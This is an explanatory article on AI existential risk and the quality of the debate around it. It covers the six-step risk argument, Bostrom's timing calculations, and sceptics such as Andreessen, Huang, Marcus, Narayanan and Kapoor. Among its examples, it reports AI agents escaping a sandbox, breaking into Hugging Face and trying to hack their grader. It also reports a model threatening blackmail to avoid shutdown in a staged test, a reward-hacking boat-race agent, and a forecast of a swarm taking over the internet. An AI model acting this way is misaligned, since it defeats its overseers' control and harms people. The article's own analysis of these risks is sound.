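# Counterarguments to AI existential risk and the quality of the public debate

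## The argument that AI could end humanity, and who disputes it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. In 1965 the mathematician and computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for the risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The word now means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The subject reached the wider public in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recounts. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence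 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Risk advocates are people who think the risk of AI ending humanity is large enough to demand action. Risk sceptics think the risk is very low or that the case for it is badly made, and many of them have no enthusiasm for AI.

### The argument in six steps

Versions of the case differ in detail, but most of them run through the same steps, and the conclusion needs all six.

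1. Developers build very capable AI. The usual threshold is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do mentally, including learning new tasks and working alone. Superintelligence lies beyond it.
2. The AI pursues goals. This requires no feelings or consciousness. A system pursues a goal, in the sense that matters here, if it reliably picks actions that bring about some outcome and finds other actions when the first ones fail.
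3. Some of those goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Such a system is misaligned, and alignment is the work of getting AI to pursue the intended goals.
4. Misaligned systems seek power, for instance money, computers, influence over people or protection against shutdown.
5. People fail to stop them, because they notice too late, cannot agree on a response or lose the contest.
6. The result is permanent. Everyone is dead, or the survivors never regain control.

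Small failures of the kind in step 3 are common. Brookings describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a computer boat race, assuming this would lead it to win. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished. In a more serious case in the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got out of their confined environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The incident is decent evidence for steps 2 and 3, and some evidence for step 4. For steps 5 and 6 there is only extrapolation. Amodei is open about extrapolating when he argues that a swarm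 with the same misalignment and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage.

### Orthogonality, convergence and self-improvement

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paper clips. It could understand everything people value and still use all its ability to make paper clips, because understanding people's values doesn't require sharing them. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will be kind. But to argue that an AI system will probably have a bad goal, the risk advocate needs a further premise about how developers actually make these systems and how much control their methods give them.

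Step 4 draws on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek survival and resources because both are useful for almost any goal. A system can't make paper clips or cure diseases if it has been switched off. Brookings quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who calls the subgoal of survival "the most dangerous scenario". Anthropic saw a small example in its own testing in 2025, when its Claude Opus 4 model, in a staged situation, sometimes threatened to reveal a man's extramarital affair if he shut it down before it had finished its task. One staged situation cannot show how strong this tendency would be in other systems, or whether training can remove it.

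Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which in turn builds better AI. It alarms people because each generation could arrive sooner than the last. If the first generation takes twelve months to build and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, the times run 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum never passes 24 months however many generations follow. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the two effects cancel, every generation takes twelve months, and there is no intelligence explosion. Much of the disagreement about speed is over which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

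Whether the process has started is less disputed than it was. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. That judgement is now out of date. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. By September Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had been the main cause of a drastic acceleration since roughly the summer. The six steps don't strictly require self-improvement. Slower progress to superintelligence might lead to the same outcome, but people would have longer to notice and correct problems, so step 5 would be harder to defend.

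### Near-certainty and a substantial chance

People use "AI risk" to refer to two rather different claims. One, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why they reject middling odds. Someone could fill a book with stories in which, two hundred years from now, exactly eight whales exist and all of them are purple, and someone else could fill another with stories in which this doesn't happen. Counting the stories wouldn't show how likely the purple whales are, because that outcome is too specific to come about unless powerful forces push toward it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that is good for people is a similarly specific outcome.

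The comparison is weakest on the point sceptics care about most, because many well-funded people are trying to build AI that is good for humans, while nobody is aiming for eight purple whales. The near-certainty therefore depends on the pair's further claim that current methods give people very little ability to choose what an AI steers toward.

Other risk advocates say only that the chance is substantial. Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, has put it at 10 to 20 per cent. The writer Scott Alexander puts it between one in five and one in three. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 per cent (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling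 with our lives*). People in the field call a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe their p(doom). Amodei is harder to place, because he warns loudly about the risks but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, whereas Hubinger estimates the risk by a particular date and allows for the possibility that nobody builds anything dangerous by then. Proof that superintelligence is fifty years off would therefore shrink Hubinger's figure to almost nothing but would not affect the claim in the book's title. A credible way to make superintelligence safe would undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent already expects humanity to survive nine times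 in ten. The case for action does not depend on near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Are you just pessimistic?* that even fifty-fifty odds would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response.

### The quarrel of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before his shares would have vested. He had not seen the company compromise safety, but he feared what the pressure to race would make it do. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.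 On 12 September Amodei published his call to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed it within nine hours. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Risk advocates then disagreed among themselves. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation including speed limits on self-improvement, but rejected a pause as infeasible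 and undesirable. A day later Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

### Who disputes the argument

Press accounts tend to group people in this debate by personality. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, puts doomers on one side, accelerationists on the other and large, cautious companies in the middle. It places LeCun with venture capitalists among the accelerationists, although he is a scientist who has spent years disputing the warnings themselves. It is more useful to group people by which step of the argument they reject.

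People who want to build advanced AI without delay often don't reject any particular one of the six steps. The best-known members of this pro-AI community of investors, company leaders, officials and researchers are the investor Marc Andreessen, Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. They argue that regulation would crush small companies and that China would take the lead if America slowed down. They also accuse the doomers of acting on behalf of firms that want rules to keep out rivals. Someone could accept all six steps and still oppose slowing down because they fear a Chinese lead more.

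LeCun disputes step 1, or its timing. He said in 2024 that general intelligence "is not going to be an event" and would take years or perhaps decades. Many academics shared his doubts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This camp also includes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks present methods need help from older, rule-based ones, and people who expect capable AI but think that factories, hospitals and governments will absorb it slowly. Some of the camp's evidence has dated badly, especially the claims from early 2025 that progress was levelling off.

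Others accept that very capable AI is coming but expect ordinary engineering to deal with steps 3 and 5. In their view, builders can test a system, find the faults and fix them, as they do with aircraft. Huang, who favors rapid development, holds a version of this view. Amodei does too, and writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He and Huang disagree largely about how much time the engineering needs. Lifland disagrees with Amodei on the same question, because he thinks the engineering needs many years of slowdown.

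Some philosophers question whether each step of the argument follows from the last, without disputing the forecasts. They ask how a thesis about which goals are possible can support a conclusion about which goals are likely, and whether an AI would be driven to take over the world just because resources are useful to it. A philosopher could raise these objections while expecting superintelligence next year.

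Other critics have no stake in AI's success, so their arguments can't be attributed to an investor's interest in faster AI. They mostly want attention on present harms and today's companies. Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the danger worse. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the company currently winning the race. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, rejected both the panic and the hype. Sinha argued that words such as "rogue agency", which reporters used for the Hugging Face incident, misdirect public concern and derail the law. Marcus belongs in this group as well as in LeCun's. After the BBC played him clips of Altman, Huang and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, Marcus (2026),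 in *Sam Altman says trust me*, called all of it "in one way or another nonsensical".

### A test for both sides

Risk advocates complain that nobody answers their argument seriously, and sceptics reply that it is too vague or untestable to answer. Readers can check the complaint by looking for critics who meet four requirements for a serious answer: they name the premise they deny, answer the strongest published version of the argument, give testable reasons, and say what would change their minds.

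Huang's CBS interview in September 2026 is a fair test case because so many people heard it. Hong (2026) reported in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* that Huang said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, called safety mainly an engineering matter and suspected the people giving the warnings of hidden motives. The engineering remark comes close to naming a premise, since it could be a denial of step 3 or of step 5, but Huang did not say which. He did not invent the date, since Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that is not the strongest version of the case. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate also expects, on balance, to see 2031, so an uneventful 2030 would be little evidence for Huang's view over Hubinger's. Huang's figure of exactly zero is also a problem because no evidence can change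 it. Huang sells the chips that the whole industry runs on, but that motive has no more bearing on whether step 3 is true than Amodei's shares in Anthropic do.

People who argue that the risk is real must likewise name the premises their conclusion needs and answer the best sceptic. Coxon's posts do poorly by this standard. They are useful testimony about what people inside the companies believe, but a reader who doubts those people learns little about why they believe it. Hubinger gave a number without showing how to derive it.

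Amodei's September essay does better because it names two premises, self-improvement and the misalignment seen in the Hugging Face incident, and makes a dated forecast. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The forecast is harder to test than it looks, because if nothing happens by then, people will argue over whether a swarm was capable of a takeover but did not try. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he does not say what evidence would convince it.

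Yudkowsky and Soares lay out their premises more plainly than almost anyone, and they have published answers to a long list of objections. But their argument is hard to test because it concerns systems that nobody has yet built. Failures in today's models support it only for readers who already accept that such failures carry over to much stronger models. *Are you just pessimistic?* contains no observation that would lead them to lower their estimate of the risk.

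## The case for building AI quickly

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that contains most of the arguments the pro-AI community still uses. Andreessen (2023) denied that AI could turn on people and argued that holding back would do more harm than going ahead. The denial has to defeat a premise of the risk argument to succeed, but the second argument doesn't, because someone could think the danger is real and still judge delay to be worse.

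### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen argues that human intelligence improves people's health, income and ability to settle conflicts, and that it lifted humanity out of subsistence farming. He expects AI to add enormously to the supply of intelligence. Every child would have a tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant, new medicines would arrive sooner, and wages would rise. Even wars would kill fewer people, because commanders would make better decisions. If much of this is right, every year of delay leaves people needlessly ill or poor, and Andreessen calls building AI "a moral obligation".

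He denies the danger by contrasting AI with animals, which fight to survive because evolution shaped them to. AI, he argues, is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He calls it "a profound category error" to expect AI to decide to kill humanity, since it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The strongest version of this argument is that natural selection gave animals their wish to survive and dominate, and it isn't obvious why training a program to write software should produce the same wish. If training doesn't produce it, step 4 of the risk argument, in which misaligned systems seek power, loses its most intuitive support.

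But step 4 depends on instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an evolved drive. A chess program isn't alive and doesn't fear death, yet it protects its king because losing the king would lose the game. Andreessen's essay doesn't mention this argument, although Bostrom had explained it at length nine years earlier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't alive either, and the break-in is hard to reconcile with the claim that software cannot pursue goals its owners didn't choose.

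The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay page by page, noticed a related inconsistency. Andreessen promises infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutors, but dismisses the danger of AI on the grounds that it is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still thought Andreessen had insulted his opponents instead of answering their arguments.

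Andreessen's questions about evidence are better. He asks what hypothesis the risk advocates are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. Those questions are still a problem for the case for near-certain doom. They are good reasons to doubt the doomers' figures, but Andreessen uses them to support confidence in the opposite conclusion, which they don't justify.

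He also borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban, and bootleggers got rich from it. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who truly fear extinction, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can copy and change. He cites as a precedent the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", after which the biggest banks grew bigger. This is a serious argument about who benefits from regulation, but it is not evidence that AI is safe, because it could be correct even if AI were lethal.

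Andreessen fully accepts one danger of AI, its use by criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. In response, he proposes enforcing existing laws and building AI defences.

### From manifesto to government policy

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that took the enthusiasm further. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", helped start it in 2022. Its adherents want technology and markets to advance as fast as possible, and its early texts disclaim any special loyalty to biological life. Someone with that view could accept the forecast that machines will replace humans but deny that this would be a catastrophe. Few politicians would defend that position in public. Andreessen embraced the movement in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, but his moral argument was more conventional. He claimed that slowing AI causes deaths that AI could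 have prevented, and that allowing those deaths is a form of murder.

Some of this outlook reached the US government. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That August, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued on X that the doomers had been wrong to expect one model to improve itself and far surpass the rest, because the leading models were clustering at similar levels of ability. Sacks at least named a premise and gave evidence against it. But that evidence concerns whether a single system will dominate, and several misaligned systems of similar ability would still be dangerous. His post also came about a year before the acceleration that Amodei attributes to AI building its successors.

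President Trump gave no such reasons when he posted in September 2026 that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", as reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026). In October, the entrepreneur Messer (2026) wrote in *The death of humanity* that humanity's death "is not coming" and that everyone telling that story was selling something. He promised "the most magical age in human history".

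In July 2026 Huang called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", and in September he urged governments to regulate practical harms instead of theoretical ones, according to Hong. Like Andreessen, he would rather governments used existing laws than wrote new ones for AI (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). When the journalist Ezra Klein put Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent to him, Huang answered that it was "not grounded on science" and that the doomers' track record was "horrible". Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang is right that nobody has calculated the figure, but without a calculation nobody can rule out 10 per cent either.

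Huang does not reject all caution. He told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can, "but not faster than we should", and about a week later Nvidia released software for keeping AI agents within their authority. His remark implies that the industry could go too fast, but he has offered no way to work out how fast that is.

### The race with China

Andreessen ended his essay with what he described as the greatest risk of all, that China would win global dominance in AI. The Chinese Communist Party, he wrote, sees AI as a means of controlling its population and will export that system of control through its telecoms networks, loans and consumer apps. He proposed the same "We win, they lose" strategy that Ronald Reagan adopted toward the Soviet Union.

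The argument depends on Andreessen's earlier claim that people will control AI. If they do, it matters a great deal which people. If a misaligned superintelligence would escape anyone's control, an American one is no safer than a Chinese one, and winning the race achieves nothing. Anyone who thinks the risk of losing control is neither zero nor certain has to weigh it against the risk of Chinese dominance. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 15 per cent and cuts the chance of Chinese dominance from 50 to 20 per cent. Racing then adds 5 points of extinction risk and removes 30 points of the other, so it makes sense only if Chinese dominance would be more than a sixth as bad as extinction. Some people would say that it is. Andreessen doesn't make this comparison because he treats the risk of extinction as nil.

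He also thinks that stopping AI is impractical, because it consists of "math and code" and a ban would need a world government that watched every computer. This argument is persuasive for small models that people can download, but less so for the most advanced ones, because their developers need vast numbers of specialized chips in data centres that are hard to hide.

### What a year of waiting costs

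The most careful argument for speed comes from Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the case that AI is an existential risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he grants that AI might kill everyone and asks whether people alive today should take the chance anyway. He compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

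He assumes that the average person now alive has 40 years left, which is world life expectancy, roughly 73, minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would provide rejuvenation medicine that keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. One divided by 0.0007 gives a remaining life of around 1,400 years. If launching today would kill everyone with probability *x*, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. Launching therefore gives a longer expected life as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

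This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent (1 − 40/60). If it added two years, the limit would be just under 5 per cent. A reader who doubts that superintelligence could soon abolish ageing therefore has good reason to reject the headline figure, even if the arithmetic is right.

Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent and each year's research removes a tenth of what remains, waiting one year cuts it by about 2 percentage points. But people in his model have a 1-in-40 chance of dying in any year before the launch. Since 80 per cent of them would have survived the launch, these deaths lower the overall chance of survival by 2 points. The gain and loss nearly balance, and the best wait is about eight months. At a starting risk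 of 5 per cent, a year's research cuts the risk by half a point and the year's deaths lower the chance of survival by more than 2, so it is best to launch at once. At 50 per cent, the first year's research cuts the risk by 5 points and the deaths lower the chance of survival by little more than 1, so a long wait is best.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then varies what people want from a longer life. These are the best waits when safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year:

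| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and each extra year adds slightly less value | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

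The speed of safety research matters more than most of these preferences. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and all years counting equally, the best wait is 9.4 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year and 3.9 years if it removes half, because the work is finished sooner. If research removes only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves so little that the best policy is to launch immediately. Adding the 3 per cent discount to that last case, however, makes the best wait 29 years. Nobody knows the real rate of safety progress nearly accurately enough to choose between these policies.

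Under the assumptions in the last row, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent, the best launch date is more than eight years away and still carries a 20.6 per cent risk.

The model's death rate is also too high for the first few years, which makes waiting look worse than it is. A 1-in-40 chance means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The rate for people now alive will rise as they grow older, so 40 years is a reasonable average for their remaining lives, but over the next few years the rate is about a third of the model's. With the lower rate, a year of waiting in the 20 per cent case loses about 0.6 points and still gains 2, which favours waiting for several years instead of eight months.

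Bostrom prefers to move quickly towards AGI and pause just before deploying it, because he expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 per cent. If decision-makers could choose the date of AGI as well as the length of the pause, the best plan would be to reach AGI immediately and then wait 1.3 years. This gives even people who take the danger seriously a reason to speed up. The strategy relies on a burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes, and on companies being willing to stop when their product is most valuable.

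Bostrom lists many ways in which an earlier pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI progress resumes with a dangerous jump, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He says that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. That caveat is easily lost in summaries, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, headed its summary with the advice that "we should go for it".

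### Who counts, and who consents

The calculation covers only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this astonishing because Bostrom had helped persuade others to care about the far future. Haggstrom recalls that Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, a one-year delay that led to 62 million deaths would be justified if it reduced the risk by that amount. Even if each death meant the loss of 1,400 years of life, around 19 ordinary lifetimes, a cut of about twelve millionths of a percentage point would be enough.

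The acceptable risk can therefore range from almost certain death to almost nothing, depending on whom the calculation counts. Bostrom acknowledges the other perspective and leaves it for future work. Governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, which a defender could cite in support of his approach. But many people who have never thought about the distant future would still mind if there were no next generation, and the calculation gives that loss no value. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Bostrom also observes that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

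Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He suspects, without citing a survey, that most would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. Bostrom does allow for caution, noting that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. But the curve he uses for this, taken from health economics, implies only mild risk aversion. Someone whose preferences matched it would refuse the coin flip but, given a simple choice between 40 years and 1,400, would accept a risk of death of about 93 per cent to get the longer life. The case for haste is much weaker if people are much more averse to early death than the curve implies.

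Haggstrom's last objection is that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing this. Andreessen's essay has no answer to the objection either, since he expects no danger that people would need to consent to. Amodei, who was still defending rapid development when Haggstrom wrote, comes closest to an answer on instrumental convergence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often a tidy theory about its behaviour turns out to be wrong. Haggstrom replied that if laboratory experience has taught Amodei why the theory fails in humanity's favour, he should share the details with everyone else.

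## The case that AI will be limited, or slow to change the world

Bostrom's calculation depends on superintelligence arriving within years and abolishing ageing soon afterwards. Many computer scientists doubt one or the other. Some think today's methods can't produce dangerous machines, while others expect very capable machines but think society will take decades to absorb them. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor have developed the second view in the most detail. Rapid progress in AI laboratories has weakened it much less than the first, because it doesn't assume that AI will stop improving.

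### Doubts about language models

The leading AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Marcus distrusted deep learning, the technique behind these models, long before they became famous. In 2012 he called it a better ladder that wouldn't necessarily get anyone to the moon. He repeated the line in 2023 slides that listed abstraction and reasoning among the things AI still did badly. In the Carnegie Council interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said researchers should stop putting all their attention on models like OpenAI's GPT-3. He wants builders to combine several approaches because none "will ever be enough on its own" (quoted in Hendrix, *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*).

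LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things, and that a system which produces one word at a time can't plan properly. He has also argued that its mistakes accumulate. If each step has an independent probability *e* of going wrong, and mistakes are never corrected, the probability that *n* steps all go right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37 per cent, and the chance of completing 1,000 is about one in 23,000. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, worries more about how people interpret test results. A model may answer correctly by exploiting a pattern in the questions, so a high score doesn't show that it has grasped the concept.

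Several of the specific claims are out of date because of later systems. LeCun said in 2022 that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it, but models were answering that question correctly about a year later. Marcus's slides used arithmetic to illustrate weak abstraction, but by mid-2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, as the essay *AI is not normal technology* recounts. The formula for accumulating errors is sound, but it assumes that nothing repairs a mistake, which is no longer true. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left AI agents alone for six days, and the agents completed all of the engineering without human help, although the research itself went badly. Mitchell's warning has lasted better because it is about what a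 test can show, so a higher score doesn't refute it.

Sceptics can answer that language models didn't achieve all this alone. A speaker at the World Science Festival credited most recent progress to the "harness", the conventional software that engineers wrap around a model, and called it symbolic AI, the older rule-based kind. That may well be an accurate account of the progress, but it offers little reassurance about the danger, because companies will build whatever works. A dangerous mixture of old and new methods would satisfy step 1 of the risk argument just as well as a pure language model.

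Marcus (2026) argues against the claim that AI will cause human extinction, without assuming that AI will stay weak. His article, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, appeared on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's posts. He accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but doesn't believe that they are trying to take over or will be anytime soon. Even if a superintelligence were hostile, he thinks, risk advocates would still have to explain how it would get from wanting to win to killing every last human, and he has never seen one do that "with nuance and sophistication". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt and finds its extinction story unconvincing. He says such writers underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works.

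This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts that everybody will die, but it has less force against the claim that people might survive but never regain control. Marcus adds that a decade of doom talk has made the AI companies richer, because investors put in more money after every warning. Even if he is right, the warnings could still be correct.

Marcus also doesn't think AI is safe. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause but not the statement about extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his view that AI will cause deaths and that the industry can't regulate itself.

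### Four stages and four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They consider AI important and compare it with electricity and the internet. They call it "normal" because they think it will probably spread through society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people in control of it and decades between the invention and its full effects. In their view, AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, so the speed of progress in laboratories matters less than most people assume.

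Between a discovery and its effects on society they see four stages. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the first three with software for lawyers, and the example extends easily to the fourth:

| Stage | What happens | Example from law | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | A better language model | Shortages of ideas, chips and data |
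| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | A legal research tool that uses the model | Unreliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Diffusion | People and firms take up the products and learn to use them | Law firms adopt the tool | Habit, training and distrust |
| Adaptation | Organizations and laws change to make full use of them | Firms and courts reorganize their work | The need for many parties to agree |

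Fast progress at one stage of developing a technology doesn't speed up the next. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours because it could play as many games against itself as it needed. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because they had to practise on real roads, where mistakes can kill. The last stage, adoption, can also take decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity hardly appeared in productivity statistics. They came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how people worked in them.

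Organizations have been even slower to adopt AI where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Caution is often sensible. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In the tests, the tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which a doctor would do only after suspecting the condition.

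Figures on how many people use AI can also mislead. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) described the error as confusing deployment with diffusion. OpenAI can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Yet almost a year after it released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users tried them on any given day.

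Many readers accepted the theory after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that their disappointment was a bad reason to accept it, because the theory predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough tomorrow would not be a good reason to reject it.

Narayanan (2026) gave a further explanation for slow adoption in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. He compared two agents that both score 70 per cent on a test. One always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a manager can safely give it those. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, which makes it nearly useless for work that nobody checks. Ordinary tests don't distinguish the two. His team measured reliability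 separately in models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that it had risen by only 5 or 10 percentage points while accuracy rose sharply.

Scott Alexander replied to the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, but that the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. As an example, he cites the social network X, which had just released an untested update of its chatbot Grok. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and afterwards millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. Alexander also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12 per cent of doctors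 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap between the two figures probably comes more from different questions and samples than from different beliefs about the future.

Working hours are the better measure for predicting economic growth, but they measure influence poorly. Alexander's example is President Trump's tariffs of April 2025. Several news outlets reported that the rates might have come from a chatbot, which the government denies. If they did, a single short session affected most of world trade without changing the figures for hours of use.

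### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, whereas risk advocates often reason that a more intelligent machine will be a more powerful one. Capability is roughly what a system can do when given a task, and Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A model that could run a bank well has no power over any bank until someone gives it access to the accounts or it gains access on its own.

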